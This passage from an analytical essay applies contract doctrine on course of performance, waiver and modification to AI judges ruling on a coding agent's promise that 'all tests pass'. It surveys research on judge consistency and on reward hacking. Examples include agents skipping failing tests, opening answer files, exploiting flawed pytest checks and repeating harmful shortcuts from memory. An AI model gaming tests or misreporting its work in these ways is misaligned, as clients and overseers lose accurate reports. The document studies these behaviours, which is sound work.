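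Past conduct also differs from past rulings. The nine nights on which the coding agent skipped tests are conduct. If a judge had decided after one of those nights that skipping tests kept the promise, that decision would be a ruling, and lawyers would call it a precedent if it guided later cases. Caputo (2026) explains in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that precedent is distinctive because it binds later judges, who must sometimes follow decisions they disagree with. Conduct is only evidence and doesn't bind anyone in this way. Most experiments on AI judges supply past rulings, so their results apply to past conduct only by analogy.

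### How much rulings vary without a history

An AI judge's reading of a legal text can depend on the wording of the question. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models about 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a car's GPS unit was an "accessory", and worded each question in nine ways. They asked, for instance, whether the policy covered the customer, whether it did not cover the customer, and whether the model agreed with a statement that the customer was covered. A judge with a settled reading of the policy would reach the same result however the question was worded.

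The models gave the same answer to all nine wordings of the question in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. GPT-4, whose answers tracked human opinion best, did so on 5 of the 138 disputes, and on another 63 only one wording changed its answer. Three of the smaller models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when the researchers used the plainest wording, so their answers can hardly have depended on the facts. The researchers warn that a party could keep rewording the question until the model gave the answer that party wanted.

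None of these models was a reasoning model, and GPT-4 is now very old. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports preliminary results from a later test in which leading commercial models were less sensitive to wording than smaller ones, but still sometimes gave implausible answers to yes-or-no questions.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, tested newer models and measured repeatability separately from agreement. They wrote 12 criteria for judging conversations between a helper and someone seeking support. Each criterion came in several wordings, including an affirmative and a negative sentence with the same meaning, and in both English and Korean. They measured consistency with a statistic called kappa, which allows for the matches that would occur by chance:

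κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, a measure of agreement, is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. When six low-cost models each judged the same requests three times, kappa for each model's agreement with itself ranged from 0.74 to 0.97. Kappa between models from different developers averaged 0.745 with the English criteria and 0.687 with the Korean ones. Substituting an equivalent wording changed a model's verdict in 11% to 15% of cases. A firm that tests its judge only by running it twice on the same requests would therefore miss much of the variation.

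Claude Opus 5.5, which Han and Kim ran for comparison, changed its verdict in at most 3.5% of the equivalent pairs, although almost a tenth of its verdicts were missing. The problem may therefore shrink as models improve. It is worst when rules are worded negatively. For example, when a Korean rule said that a counsellor must not finish without summarising, Claude Haiku 4.5 noted that the counsellor had summarised but still found a violation. A promise such as "I won't leave any test failing" could lead to the same mistake.

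Average accuracy can hide changes of this kind. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on questions about legal documents, asked either 17 at a time or one at a time. The small model Qwen-3.5-4B changed 87 of its 510 answers between the two formats, but its correct answers fell only from 399 to 395 because its new mistakes nearly cancelled out its corrections.

Close agreement can be misleading too. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people and models on 25 questions about what is legally reasonable. The models' answers varied much less than people's. A panel of AI judges may therefore agree on what "passing" means even when the people who use the word are divided.

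### Whether past decisions steady a judge

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025; first released in 2023) compared past cases with written rules as a guide to decisions. The goal was to match a particular community's or group's decisions about whether to keep or remove Reddit comments and how toxic posts were. Some participants worked from rules. Others saw 15 similar past cases and marked the ones that applied, and the system derived the decision from the marked cases. The researchers also ran both methods with language models.

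Past cases led to more accurate decisions than rules did in four of the five groups, by 16 to 23 percentage points when people decided and by 21 to 33 points when language models did. But in those four groups, the improvement depended on making the past cases binding. People who read the cases but could decide as they liked were not significantly more accurate than people who worked from rules.

Contract law treats past conduct in the looser way, as something the judge considers and may reject. This result is therefore discouraging for anyone who hopes that showing a judge the record will be enough. Chen and Zhang also treated the past decisions as correct, whereas the coding agent's record may consist of shortcuts. They measured accuracy, which is related to agreement between judges but distinct from it.

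Training can also make a judge more consistent. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six models 500 conversations and 57 rules, simplified from the ones OpenAI publishes for its own models. The models judged each conversation against a list of rules all at once and, in separate runs, against each rule on the list. A conversation that breaks any one rule also breaks the list, so the two methods should give the same verdict. The verdicts conflicted on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the list had two rules and on 40% to 80% when it had all 57.

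The models were nearly always more lenient when given the whole list of rules than when given one rule at a time. For example, an assistant had told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given the full list. An AI judge that checks a night's work against a long list of promises may likewise excuse skipped tests, so it should judge each promise in a separate run.

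Liao and colleagues then trained one model, Gemma-4-31B, by rewarding it when its verdict on the whole list matched the verdict implied by its separate judgments. On new conversations, its inconsistency rate fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Rewriting the rules without changing the judge also helped. The two best rewrites made verdicts consistent in about a fifth of conversations and inconsistent in 4%. Both stated which rules took priority, much as section 1-303 ranks the sources of meaning.

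However, the model was trained to match its own earlier judgments, not those of whoever wrote the rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which also refines rules to make AI judges more consistent, acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee the reading the rule-maker intended.

### How closely AI judges follow the record they receive

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that earlier researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The task was to decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) traces to the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The experiment varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions,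 but sympathy did not. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern, and Posner and Saran could not prompt GPT-4o into behaving more like them.

In a second experiment, Posner and collaborators asked human judges and AI models which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report of a 2026 lecture by Posner, says that the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules with complete consistency and no errors. Posner was not sure that this was a strength, since law students are similarly rigid, and he asked the audience whether they would want law students to be judges.

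These results don't show that an AI judge would give an agent's habits the same weight as precedent. Judges are supposed to follow precedent, but when they look at past conduct, they are supposed to ask whether it proves anything.

Refund decisions are a closer comparison. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, gave models a written policy, a customer's request and three past cases, then switched only the decisions recorded on those cases. One customer wanted a refund for a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, one hour over the limit for a guaranteed refund. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in none of six attempts when the past cases were labeled "deny", and in all six when the same cases were labeled "approve".

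Across 65 close calls under nine public policies, the switch raised DeepSeek's approval rate by an average of 42 percentage points. It raised the rates for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 by between 31 and 33 points, although the researchers tested Claude only on policies they had invented.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. DeepSeek approved a request less often when the request appeared beside past cases that deserved approval, perhaps because it looked weaker by comparison. With no past cases, DeepSeek approved 55.1% of requests.

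| Decision recorded on the three past cases | Approval rate beside cases that deserved approval | Approval rate beside cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

The past cases in this test were copies of the request with only a few details changed. When the researchers used similarly altered copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions fell to 9 points.

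The coding agent's nights look more like near-copies. They involve the same repository, the same promise and often the same failing test. Under the Canadian order, the judge consults them only when the promise is a close call. Each night's record also tends to contain something like a decision, such as a score of 100 or a line saying the client accepted the work. If an AI judge responds to such a line as DeepSeek responded to the word "approve", it will lean towards the narrow reading even if the client never knew about the skipped tests.

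So an AI judge may follow a supplied history closely, whether or not it is good evidence. Past conduct would then make rulings more consistent if all the judges saw the same record, but it could make them less consistent if one judge saw nights selected by the deployer and another saw nights selected by the client. This is an inference from refund requests, where the record contained an organisation's decisions rather than a party's conduct.

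One safeguard is to remove scores and lines about acceptance from the record, then restore only those that reflect what the client knew. Yao and colleagues tested a related check, in which a model decided each past case again from its facts before the main model saw it. When they made a random quarter of the stored decisions wrong, the unchecked record moved DeepSeek's rulings about 18 points toward the errors, compared with less than 10 points with the check. But the checking models also made mistakes, and the check fell short of its goal on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance.

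### An experiment on agents' promises

No published study appears to have measured whether judges agree more about an agent's promise when they can see its past conduct. To find out, researchers would need promises whose meaning they know but the judges don't. Arbel and Hoffman did this with contracts by hiding a clause that the parties had signed.

For agents, the researchers could recruit pairs of people to act as client and deployer. Before each job, the pair would agree in writing on what "all tests pass" requires, and the researchers would seal the note. The client would then write a short, ambiguous request, and the agent would make its promise in the same words. Half the notes should specify the broad reading and half the narrow one, so that a judge who always assumes the usual meaning is right only half the time.

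The judges would rule on each promise with different records of earlier nights:

| Record | What it contains | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the promise and its background | How judges rule from the text |
| Informative | Conduct that fits the sealed meaning, which the client knew about and accepted | Whether good evidence helps |
| Misleading | Conduct that fits the other reading, which the client didn't know about | Whether bad evidence does harm |
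| Neutral | Nights on which every test passed without difficulty | Whether extra text alone changes rulings |

Each of the three records would appear once with the nightly scores and once without them. Adding a condition with no record makes seven. An eighth would replace the conduct with three earlier rulings, to compare the two directly. With 120 promises, six AI judges, two equivalent wordings of the question and five runs of each, the experiment would need 57,600 rulings. This is feasible, since Han and Kim's study used 51,744 requests. Lawyers could judge a smaller sample.

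The researchers would measure repeatability by how often a judge's five runs match, and agreement by kappa between different judges. To measure constancy, they would show each judge the record as it stood after three, ten and twenty nights, then repeat the test with a newer version of each judge. They would count how often the ruling changed although the sealed meaning had not. They should also ask some questions on the client's behalf and some on the deployer's. Arbel and Hoffman found that their models answered consistently across the two parties' framings about 85% of the time.

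The researchers would also have to measure accuracy against the sealed notes, because judges may agree more often even if the record misleads them. Suppose there are two readings and each judge independently chooses the right one with probability p. Two judges then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 58% when p is 0.7. Agreement rises to 82% whether the record raises p to 0.9 or lowers it to 0.1.

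Runs on the same promise are not independent, so the researchers should calculate the change in agreement for each promise and then average the changes. If these changes have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average has a standard error of about 2.7 points (30/√120), and the experiment would usually detect a true change of 8 points or more.

If the informative record raised accuracy and the misleading one barely changed it, the judges would be weighing the evidence. If the misleading record instead lowered accuracy sharply, they would be following whatever record they received. The refund results make this second outcome quite likely. The case for using past conduct would then depend on how well the earlier steps had filtered the record before the judges saw it.

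Some pairs should write their notes separately, without agreeing on a meaning. Where the two notes differ, the correct ruling is that the parties had no shared meaning. If judges rule that way when they see only the promise, but find a shared meaning once they have read the record of past conduct, reading the record led them to the wrong ruling.

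## How the first loophole can become the accepted meaning

A judge's rulings shape the coding agent's record, because they determine which conduct scores well, and that conduct becomes evidence in the next dispute. If a judge treats one skipped test as a sign that "passing" allows skipping, the agent has more reason to skip tests, and the judge will soon have more skips to consider. The result is entrenchment, in which later judges accept a loophole as the promise's meaning because the agent exploited it earlier.

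### From one skipped test to a habit

Suppose the coding agent normally repairs whatever makes a test fail. During training it sometimes varies its behavior at random, which is called exploration, and so finds actions that may score better than its usual ones. On one task it skips a failing test instead of repairing the fault. The test command reports no failures, the client accepts the work and nobody objects. The next time a judge interprets the promise, the record includes a skip that drew no complaint, so the judge is slightly more willing to accept the narrow reading. Another skip is now less likely to count as a breach, so on average it scores higher than the first one did. Training therefore makes skipping more common, and each further skip gives the judge more evidence of the same kind.

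This can happen without anyone planning it, and even if the agent doesn't know that a judge reads its record. Training only has to reward skips a little more often than before. A judge can often stop the process by requiring that the client knew about each skip, but this won't work if the client reads the reports and is too busy to reply.

Some invented figures illustrate how quickly this could happen. Skipping a test saves the agent work worth 0.7 points, but the agent loses 1 point if the judge rules for the broad reading. If p is the chance of that ruling, a skip changes the agent's expected score by 0.7 − p, so skipping raises its expected score once p falls below 0.7. In this example, p equals the probability the judge gives to the broad reading. The trusting judge and the wary judge both start with that probability at 80%, and each keeps its earlier likelihood ratio for a skip.

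| Unchallenged skips on record | Broad reading, trusting judge | Expected gain from another skip | Broad reading, wary judge | Expected gain from another skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | −0.10 | 80% | −0.10 |
| 1 | 57% | +0.13 | 75% | −0.05 |
| 2 | 31% | +0.39 | 68% | +0.02 |
| 3 | 13% | +0.57 | 62% | +0.08 |

With the trusting judge, one exploratory skip is enough to make skipping worthwhile for the agent, while with the wary judge it takes two. The wary judge's allowance for the agent's self-interest therefore delays the loophole's entrenchment but doesn't prevent it. If the client's engineer knew about the skip and could easily have objected, the wary judge's probability falls to about 50% after one skip, and the delay disappears.

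A judge who allows that the agent might always skip, whatever it has promised, does better. That judge's probability for the broad reading never falls below about 72.5%, because a long run of skips starts to look like a fixed habit. Skipping is then never worthwhile for the agent, though only by a small margin. If a skip were worth 0.75 points instead of 0.7, skipping would become worthwhile after the first skip.

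The table also leaves out repairs. One costly repair multiplies the wary judge's odds on the broad reading by six. After two skips and one such repair, the judge gives that reading a 93% probability, and another skip would lose 0.23 points on average. Entrenchment is therefore most likely when the record contains few costly repairs. This may be because the relationship is new, because retraining has made the older nights irrelevant, or because the deployer chose which nights to show.

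Some judges always rule for whichever reading seems more likely. A loophole is harder to establish with these judges, but their rulings change abruptly once the broad reading drops below 50%. That takes two skips with the trusting judge's figures and five with the wary judge's. The agent loses 0.3 points for each skip before the change and gains 0.7 for each one after it.

Past rulings can make a loophole the accepted meaning sooner. If the record shows that a judge counted last night's skip as keeping the promise, an AI judge may simply follow that ruling, as models followed the recorded decisions in Yao and colleagues' refund cases.

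### Stable readings and good readings

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a machine learning theory of this kind of feedback, in which predictions change what they predict. For example, if a bank expects a borrower to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on recent data, those data partly reflect the model's earlier predictions.

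Let θ stand for the model's settings, D(θ) for the data that appear once people respond to that model, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss, or error, on a data point z. Each round of retraining chooses the settings that would have done best on the previous round's data:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ)

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data it produces. A stable model can therefore be the best fit to its own data even when a different model would have led to better data.

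Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecaster who says 70% will see heads 74% of the time, so the next forecast is 74%. The forecasts settle at 75%, where they match the chance of heads. But a forecast of about 83% would have a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188), because it would raise the chance of heads to about 77% and make the result easier to predict.

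In the coding case, θ is the judge's reading and D(θ) is the conduct that the reading encourages. A judge who keeps updating could settle on a reading that fits the agent's conduct, even when a different reading would have led to better conduct.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if three conditions hold. The loss must be smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a rate of at most β. It must also be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least γ and so has a single minimum. Lastly, a small change in the model must cause only a small change in the data: the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) can be at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′, where ε is less than γ/β. Each round of retraining then shrinks the distance between any two starting models to at most εβ/γ of what it was, so both converge to the same stable point. If the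 loss also changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data, the stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, so they are close when the data respond only weakly to the model.

The coding agent breaks the condition on small changes because a tiny change in the judge's reading can reverse its conduct. It repairs faults while the chance of a broad ruling is above 0.7 and skips tests once it falls below that. Such thresholds are common. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) mention schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff.

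The coding agent's response reinforces the judge's reading, whereas a threshold response that works against the prediction can make retraining swing back and forth forever. A judge might set p to the share of recent nights on which the agent repaired a failing test. If p starts at 0.8, the agent always repairs and p rises to 1. If p starts at 0.6, the agent always skips and p falls to 0. Both 0 and 1 are stable, so a few early skips can decide which one the judge reaches.

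The analogy fails in an important way here. Under the theory, the two end points are equally good because the judge predicts the agent's conduct perfectly at both 0 and 1. But the judge's task is to work out what the promise meant, and a client who was promised working code is much worse off at 0. A loss that counted this harm would separate the two, but the judge couldn't define it without already knowing what the agent had promised. A real judge also has evidence that doesn't change with the agent's conduct: the words of the promise, the client's request and the state of the repository that night. The more weight the judge gives to that evidence, the less the theory applies.

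The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same response, which is doubtful for an agent with memory. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets each round's data depend on the previous round's data as well as on the current model. In one of its examples, retraining settles only if ε is below 1/2, whereas the limit without memory is 1. At ε = 0.6, each change in the model is 1.2 times as large as the last. An agent that remembers earlier nights may therefore keep a judge's reading from settling, even when an agent without memory that responded just as strongly would not.

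Farina and Perdomo avoid these restrictions by choosing at random among the models from successive rounds of a suitable learning method. They prove that this mixture becomes stable however people respond, though a stable mixture isn't necessarily a good one. A school might accept a random choice of model, but a judge who used this method would be choosing the meaning of a promise at random.

### Agents that repeat their own shortcuts

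Researchers have tested parts of this process separately, but apparently never with a judge whose interpretation of the promise could change. There is good evidence that an agent that finds a shortcut tends to repeat it.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave models text games and a set of files, one of which contained the answer. Software recorded a hack whenever a model opened that file. The memory experiment used Wordle, in which a player has a few guesses to find a five-letter word. GPT-5-codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 runs of ten games and could remember the earlier games in the run. The models often needed several games to find the file. After opening it once, a model almost always opened it again, and hacking was far more common after a first hack than overall.

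The basic instructions gave the rules of the game but didn't prohibit reading other files, so opening the file exploited a gap in the wording, just as skipping a test does. Explicitly forbidding hacks made them rarer but didn't eliminate them. In most of the games and models tested, hacking also increased with difficulty. The agent may therefore be least likely to make a repair on the nights when it would be hard, which is when a judge would learn most from one.

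The result doesn't prove that one hack causes the next, although Roth and colleagues describe hacking as addictive. If the agent had been certain to hack in half the runs and certain not to in the other half, a first hack would have predicted a second just as well. A model that has found the file can also go straight to it next time. Whatever the explanation, the later hacks are poor evidence of how the agent understood the rules, because they follow almost automatically from the first. Two other models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, never hacked in this test.

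An agent with memory can also repeat with one customer a shortcut it took with another. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, an agent received a record of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated what had worked before, against the interests of the user or the business, in more than 60% of cases. For example, one medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Without the record, no model acted against those interests in any case.

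The researchers wrote these records to tempt the models, so the rate doesn't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. But they also let a customer-service agent build its own memory over 100 rounds of simulated conversation, and tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its conduct was steady until round 60, when it suddenly deteriorated. The logs showed that in the preceding ten rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it.

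Of these results, the refund comes closest to a first loophole that becomes a rule, although it is a single simulated history. The high rating came from the customer who received the money, and the business that paid had not approved anything. A judge who treated the rating as acceptance would make the same mistake as the agent. When Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and decide independently, the average rate of harmful choices in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, so past success kept much of its influence.

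Even a clear correction may not undo what an agent has learned. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a coding model on programming problems and scored it with deliberately flawed pytest checks. One flaw let the model submit an object that counted as equal to whatever answer the check expected. After 164 steps of training, the model was exploiting such flaws in a quarter of its attempts. At about step 180, when the rate was 40%, the researchers switched a copy of the model to complete checks, and its rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. After 80 steps on the complete checks, they brought back the flawed ones. The rate was back at a quarter 22 steps later, compared with 164 steps the first time.

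While the model was behaving well, it was still about as likely as before to recognise a hacked solution and explain why the flawed tests would accept it. Some of the faster relapse may come from the model's extra training in general, and the researchers had planted the flaws themselves. Still, if a client objects once and then goes quiet, the agent may go back to skipping tests in less time than it took to start. It may also switch to a different shortcut, such as memorising the tests' expected answers once it can no longer skip them. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three flaws, at least 85% of the remaining hacks used the one still open.

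In these experiments, the scoring standard changed only when the researchers changed it, whereas in the coding case the judge's standard changes in response to the agent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), argues that when models and their evaluators adapt to each other, they often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them. This is a hypothesis about training in general, but a judge who updates their reading of a promise based on the agent's conduct is the kind of evaluator it describes.

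### Agents whose shortcuts became rarer

Repeated self-improvement can also reduce exploitation. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system that rewrites the code around an AI research agent without changing the underlying model. In eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven.

To measure reward hacking, the researchers asked successive versions of the agent to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. They then put those programs into real training runs to see how much of the speed-up remained. The original agent hacked in 55% of 38 test combinations, the version from step 47 in 39%, and the final version in 32%. An agent that human engineers had developed over two years also hacked in 39%.

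The fall amounts to about nine of the 38 combinations in a single lineage, and the researchers can't tell which rewrites caused it. The way the system chose rewrites may help explain the fall, though nobody tested this. The agent could see one set of scores as it worked, but the system kept a rewrite only if it improved results on a hidden set, so a trick that raised only the visible score would not have helped a rewrite get selected. The equivalent in the coding case is a judge whose standard doesn't depend on the agent's record, so that the agent gains no more from the tenth skip than from the first.

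Outside criticism can help too. Shi, Wang and colleagues (*ANCHOR*, 2026) attached a separate AI supervisor to agents that train on tasks they set for themselves. They used a test from Shao and colleagues to measure how often a model resists repeating what its memory records as successful. For one model with 8 billion parameters, self-training cut that rate from 61.0% to 34.1%. Adding fixed written instructions raised it to 43.9%, while the supervisor's regular comments raised it to 73.2%. The smallest model they tested was no more resistant with the supervisor than after ordinary self-training.

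Some agents largely abandon a bad habit without a supervisor, as Claude did after the first round of the Diner's Dilemma in *When Agents Lie*. But the other players could see what Claude had done and rate its trustworthiness. A client who never opens the log doesn't put that pressure on the coding agent.

### When extra work becomes an obligation

Generous conduct can also become entrenched. Suppose the judge initially gives the broad reading a probability of 50%, so a skip earns the agent 0.2 points on average. One night the agent makes a burdensome repair as a favour. Using the wary judge's figures, the probability of the broad reading rises to 86%, so the judge is now likely to treat repairs as something the agent owes. A skip the following night would lose the agent 0.16 points on average.

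An agent's generosity becomes the accepted meaning of its promise faster than a loophole does, because the wary judge gives so much weight to conduct that goes against the agent's own interest. The judge's caution about accepting skipped work therefore also makes generosity risky for the agent. Companies face this problem too, as Shell found when its earlier concessions to Nanakuli counted against it.

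Bernstein's criticism of the Code applies to favours as well as to tolerance. Defenders of the Code reply that Bernstein has at most shown that relying on custom works badly under some conditions, as Gillette (2004) summarises their position. The reply is strongest where the other side depends on the extra work. If the client stopped running its own checks because the agent always repaired the faults, treating the repairs as a favour would leave the client unprotected if the agent stopped making them.

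An agent that cares only about its current score has no reason to worry about setting a precedent for later nights, but it also has no reason to do the favour. The extra work adds nothing to its score in that episode, so training will tend to eliminate the favour. Skipping spreads more easily because each skip benefits the agent on the night it happens.

The deployer does look ahead, because it pays for the agent's computing time and for any breach. If favours can become obligations, the deployer is safest telling the agent to do what it promised and nothing more. An agent with that instruction might notice a security hole in the client's checkout page while repairing something else, and leave it alone so that the client doesn't start to expect security checks every night.

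## Choosing between interpretation, waiver and modification

In the earlier example, the coding agent promised on Monday to hand over the repository, with all tests passing, after each of six nightly runs. On the first three nights it skipped a failing checkout test. The client's lead engineer read about this in the log every morning and said nothing. On the fourth night the agent skipped the test again, and the client complained. A judge who accepts all these facts can still rule in any of three ways.

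| Ruling | What the promise required on Monday | Nights the client tolerated | Remaining nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | No reported failures | The agent kept its promise | The agent may skip tests |
| Waiver | Working code | The client excused the skips | Working code again, once the client gives notice |
| Modification | Working code | The skips are allowed from the date of the change | The agent may skip tests until both sides agree otherwise |

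### What the Code requires for each ruling

A court interprets a term under subsection (d) of section 1-303. It finds waiver or modification under subsection (f), which applies only to a term "inconsistent with the course of performance". Under the narrow reading, skipping a test is consistent with the promise, so the client had nothing to waive. A judge who finds a waiver has therefore already decided that the promise required more than the agent did.

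Under section 2-209, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Modification, Rescission and Waiver*, a modification is binding even if one side gives nothing in return. It must still be made in good faith, and according to the official comment published by the Hawaii State Legislature, a party can't extort one without a legitimate commercial reason. If the agent announced an hour before the deadline that it would deliver only if skipped tests counted as passing, the client's reluctant "fine" might not change the promise.

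A modification also requires both sides to agree, in words or by conduct. Benesch's *Course of Performance as Contract Amendment or Waiver* (2026), a law firm's survey of recent cases, describes a California employer that promoted an employee and changed the pay scheme without the written amendment their contract required. The court enforced the new terms because both sides had carried them out. The coding agent's client only kept quiet, which is much weaker evidence that it agreed to a change.

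A waiver is easier to undo than a modification. The client can withdraw it for work the agent hasn't yet done by giving reasonable notice that it will insist on the term again, unless withdrawal would be unjust because the other side has materially changed its position in reliance on the waiver. A deployer that had sold the agent's computing time to another customer might be able to argue this, but one that merely let the agent carry on would not. How much notice is reasonable depends on the fix, since the deployer can change an instruction in an afternoon but needs longer to retrain the agent.

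It can be hard to tell whether a waiver covers only past obligations or future ones as well. A New York court found this especially hard in long relationships with repeated performance, in a 2017 decision quoted in the Commercial Division Blog's *Parties' Course of Conduct Trumps No-Oral-Waiver Clause* (2017). The coding agent's fourth night raises this problem because the client had excused three skips and had not yet objected to any.

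Subsection (f) mentions only a course of performance. If the agent makes a new promise every evening, the client's silence about Tuesday's work can excuse Tuesday's breach, but Wednesday's promise is a new one, and the earlier nights count only as a course of dealing. For such an agent, a shortcut the client tolerated therefore carries over into later promises mainly through a ruling on what those promises mean.

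### The preference for waiver

An official comment to section 2-208, the older section on course of performance, applies when courts can't easily decide whether an act sheds light on a contract's meaning or waives a term. Under the version published by the Hawaii State Legislature, courts should prefer waiver whenever waiver, together with the right to withdraw it, is needed to keep commercial contracts flexible and to "prevent surprise or other hardship". A party is freer to make a concession if it can later withdraw it. The notice requirement also protects the other party, which learns that the concession is over before it is held to the stricter term.

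The comment's authority varies by state. Washington repealed its section 2-208 in 2012, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 62A.2 RCW Dispositions*, while the New York State Senate still publishes New York's version. The official comments to section 1-303, as printed in the DC Code, don't repeat the preference.

The preference also applies only where there is real doubt. Shell relied on it in the dispute with Nanakuli, but the Ninth Circuit ruled that a jury could find Shell's conduct unambiguous. Like Shell, the coding agent's client made a concession and now wants to call it a waiver. But Shell decided each time to charge less, in a market where suppliers routinely did so. An engineer who doesn't answer a log entry may not have decided anything, so there is more doubt, and waiver is the safer ruling.

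The choice greatly affects what the agent gains from its next skip. In the earlier example, the expected gain was 0.7 points minus the probability of a ruling for the broad reading. If later judges follow a ruling that the promise always allowed skipping, each skip gains 0.7. If the judge instead finds a waiver and the client withdraws it, the probability of a ruling for the broad reading returns to 80% and a skip loses 0.1. The loss is close to 0.3 if the client states plainly in the notice that skipped tests don't count.

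Waiver leaves the high scores from the excused nights in place, and training may already have made skipping more common. If a client takes a month to object, the agent will have been rewarded for a month of skips. A waiver also won't help for long if the next judge counts the excused nights as evidence of what the promise meant, because the loophole would then become the accepted meaning.

### Clauses saying that tolerance waives nothing

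A client could try to avoid the problem with a no-waiver clause, under which failing to enforce a right doesn't give it up. Courts don't always enforce these clauses. Benesch describes a 2008 Delaware case in which a landlord with such a clause let a tenant renew a lease despite earlier late payments. The tenant committed no further defaults for five years, but the landlord then cited the late payments to refuse a second renewal. The court held that the clause let the landlord insist on strict compliance in future but didn't revive defaults the landlord had overlooked for years.

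Another Delaware court went further in 2025. Members of a company had long known that a fellow member hadn't made a required payment, and they had never demanded it. The court concluded that by waiting so long, they had waived both the breach and the no-waiver clause. The reasoning is that a party can waive the clause like any other term.

Clauses that require a signed document for any change have a similar weakness. Under the official comment to section 2-209, they don't stop the parties' later conduct from having other legal effects, such as a waiver. Hillman (1988) observes that parties often adjust their contracts informally, whatever they intended when they signed. People also often sign documents without reading them. But in a 1986 dispute over metal blanks for drill bits, a federal appeals court held that an informal change could count as a waiver only if the other party had reasonably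 and materially relied on it, according to LexPlug's *Wisconsin Knife Works v. National Metal Crafters Case Brief*.

An ordinary no-waiver clause protects the client from losing a right, but the deployer can still argue that the promise always allowed skipping, so there was no right to lose. A clause that bars the use of past conduct to interpret the promise would serve the client better. Benesch cites a 2020 decision that enforced a clause that barred using any course of dealing or course of performance to "explain or modify" any term. Under the Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 1-302*, parties can generally agree to vary the Code's effects like this, though they can't disclaim good faith.

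A narrower clause is often enough. The client could write that accepting a repository with skipped tests never means that skipped tests count as passing. The judge could still use past conduct to interpret the rest of the agreement.

### Safeguards and their costs

If the parties have no such clause, the judge can still limit the record's influence. The strongest safeguard is to start each dispute from the reading the judge recorded before seeing any history, ignoring both the agent's past conduct and the last ruling. In the table below, the frozen judge always gives the broad reading a probability of 80%, while the wary judge updates as before. The last row assumes that a client who wanted working code would write such a message 5% of the time, and one who didn't mind skips would write it 60% of the time.

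| Record before the disputed night | Broad reading, wary judge | Expected gain from a skip | Broad reading, frozen judge | Expected gain from a skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | −0.10 | 80% | −0.10 |
| Three unchallenged skips | 62% | +0.08 | 80% | −0.10 |
| Two skips and one costly repair | 93% | −0.23 | 80% | −0.10 |
| A message from the client that skips are fine | 25% | +0.45 | 80% | −0.10 |

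With the frozen judge, the agent never gains from skipping, however many skips it has accumulated. Favours don't become obligations either, because doing a burdensome repair doesn't change how the judge reads the promise. The drawback appears in the last row, where the judge ignores an honest practice that the client and the agent share. If the agent does exactly what the client wants, the judge is still 80% likely to rule that it broke its promise, so training will push it towards repairs that nobody asked for.

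Freezing also preserves a poor first reading. If the judge had started at 60%, a skip would gain 0.1 points every night, and no number of repairs would change that.

A compromise is to let only the client's informed acceptance change the reading. The three skips would then leave it at 80%, while the message would lower it to 25%. This rule would miss understandings that the client never put into words. It would also create work for the client, who may start approving reports without reading them.

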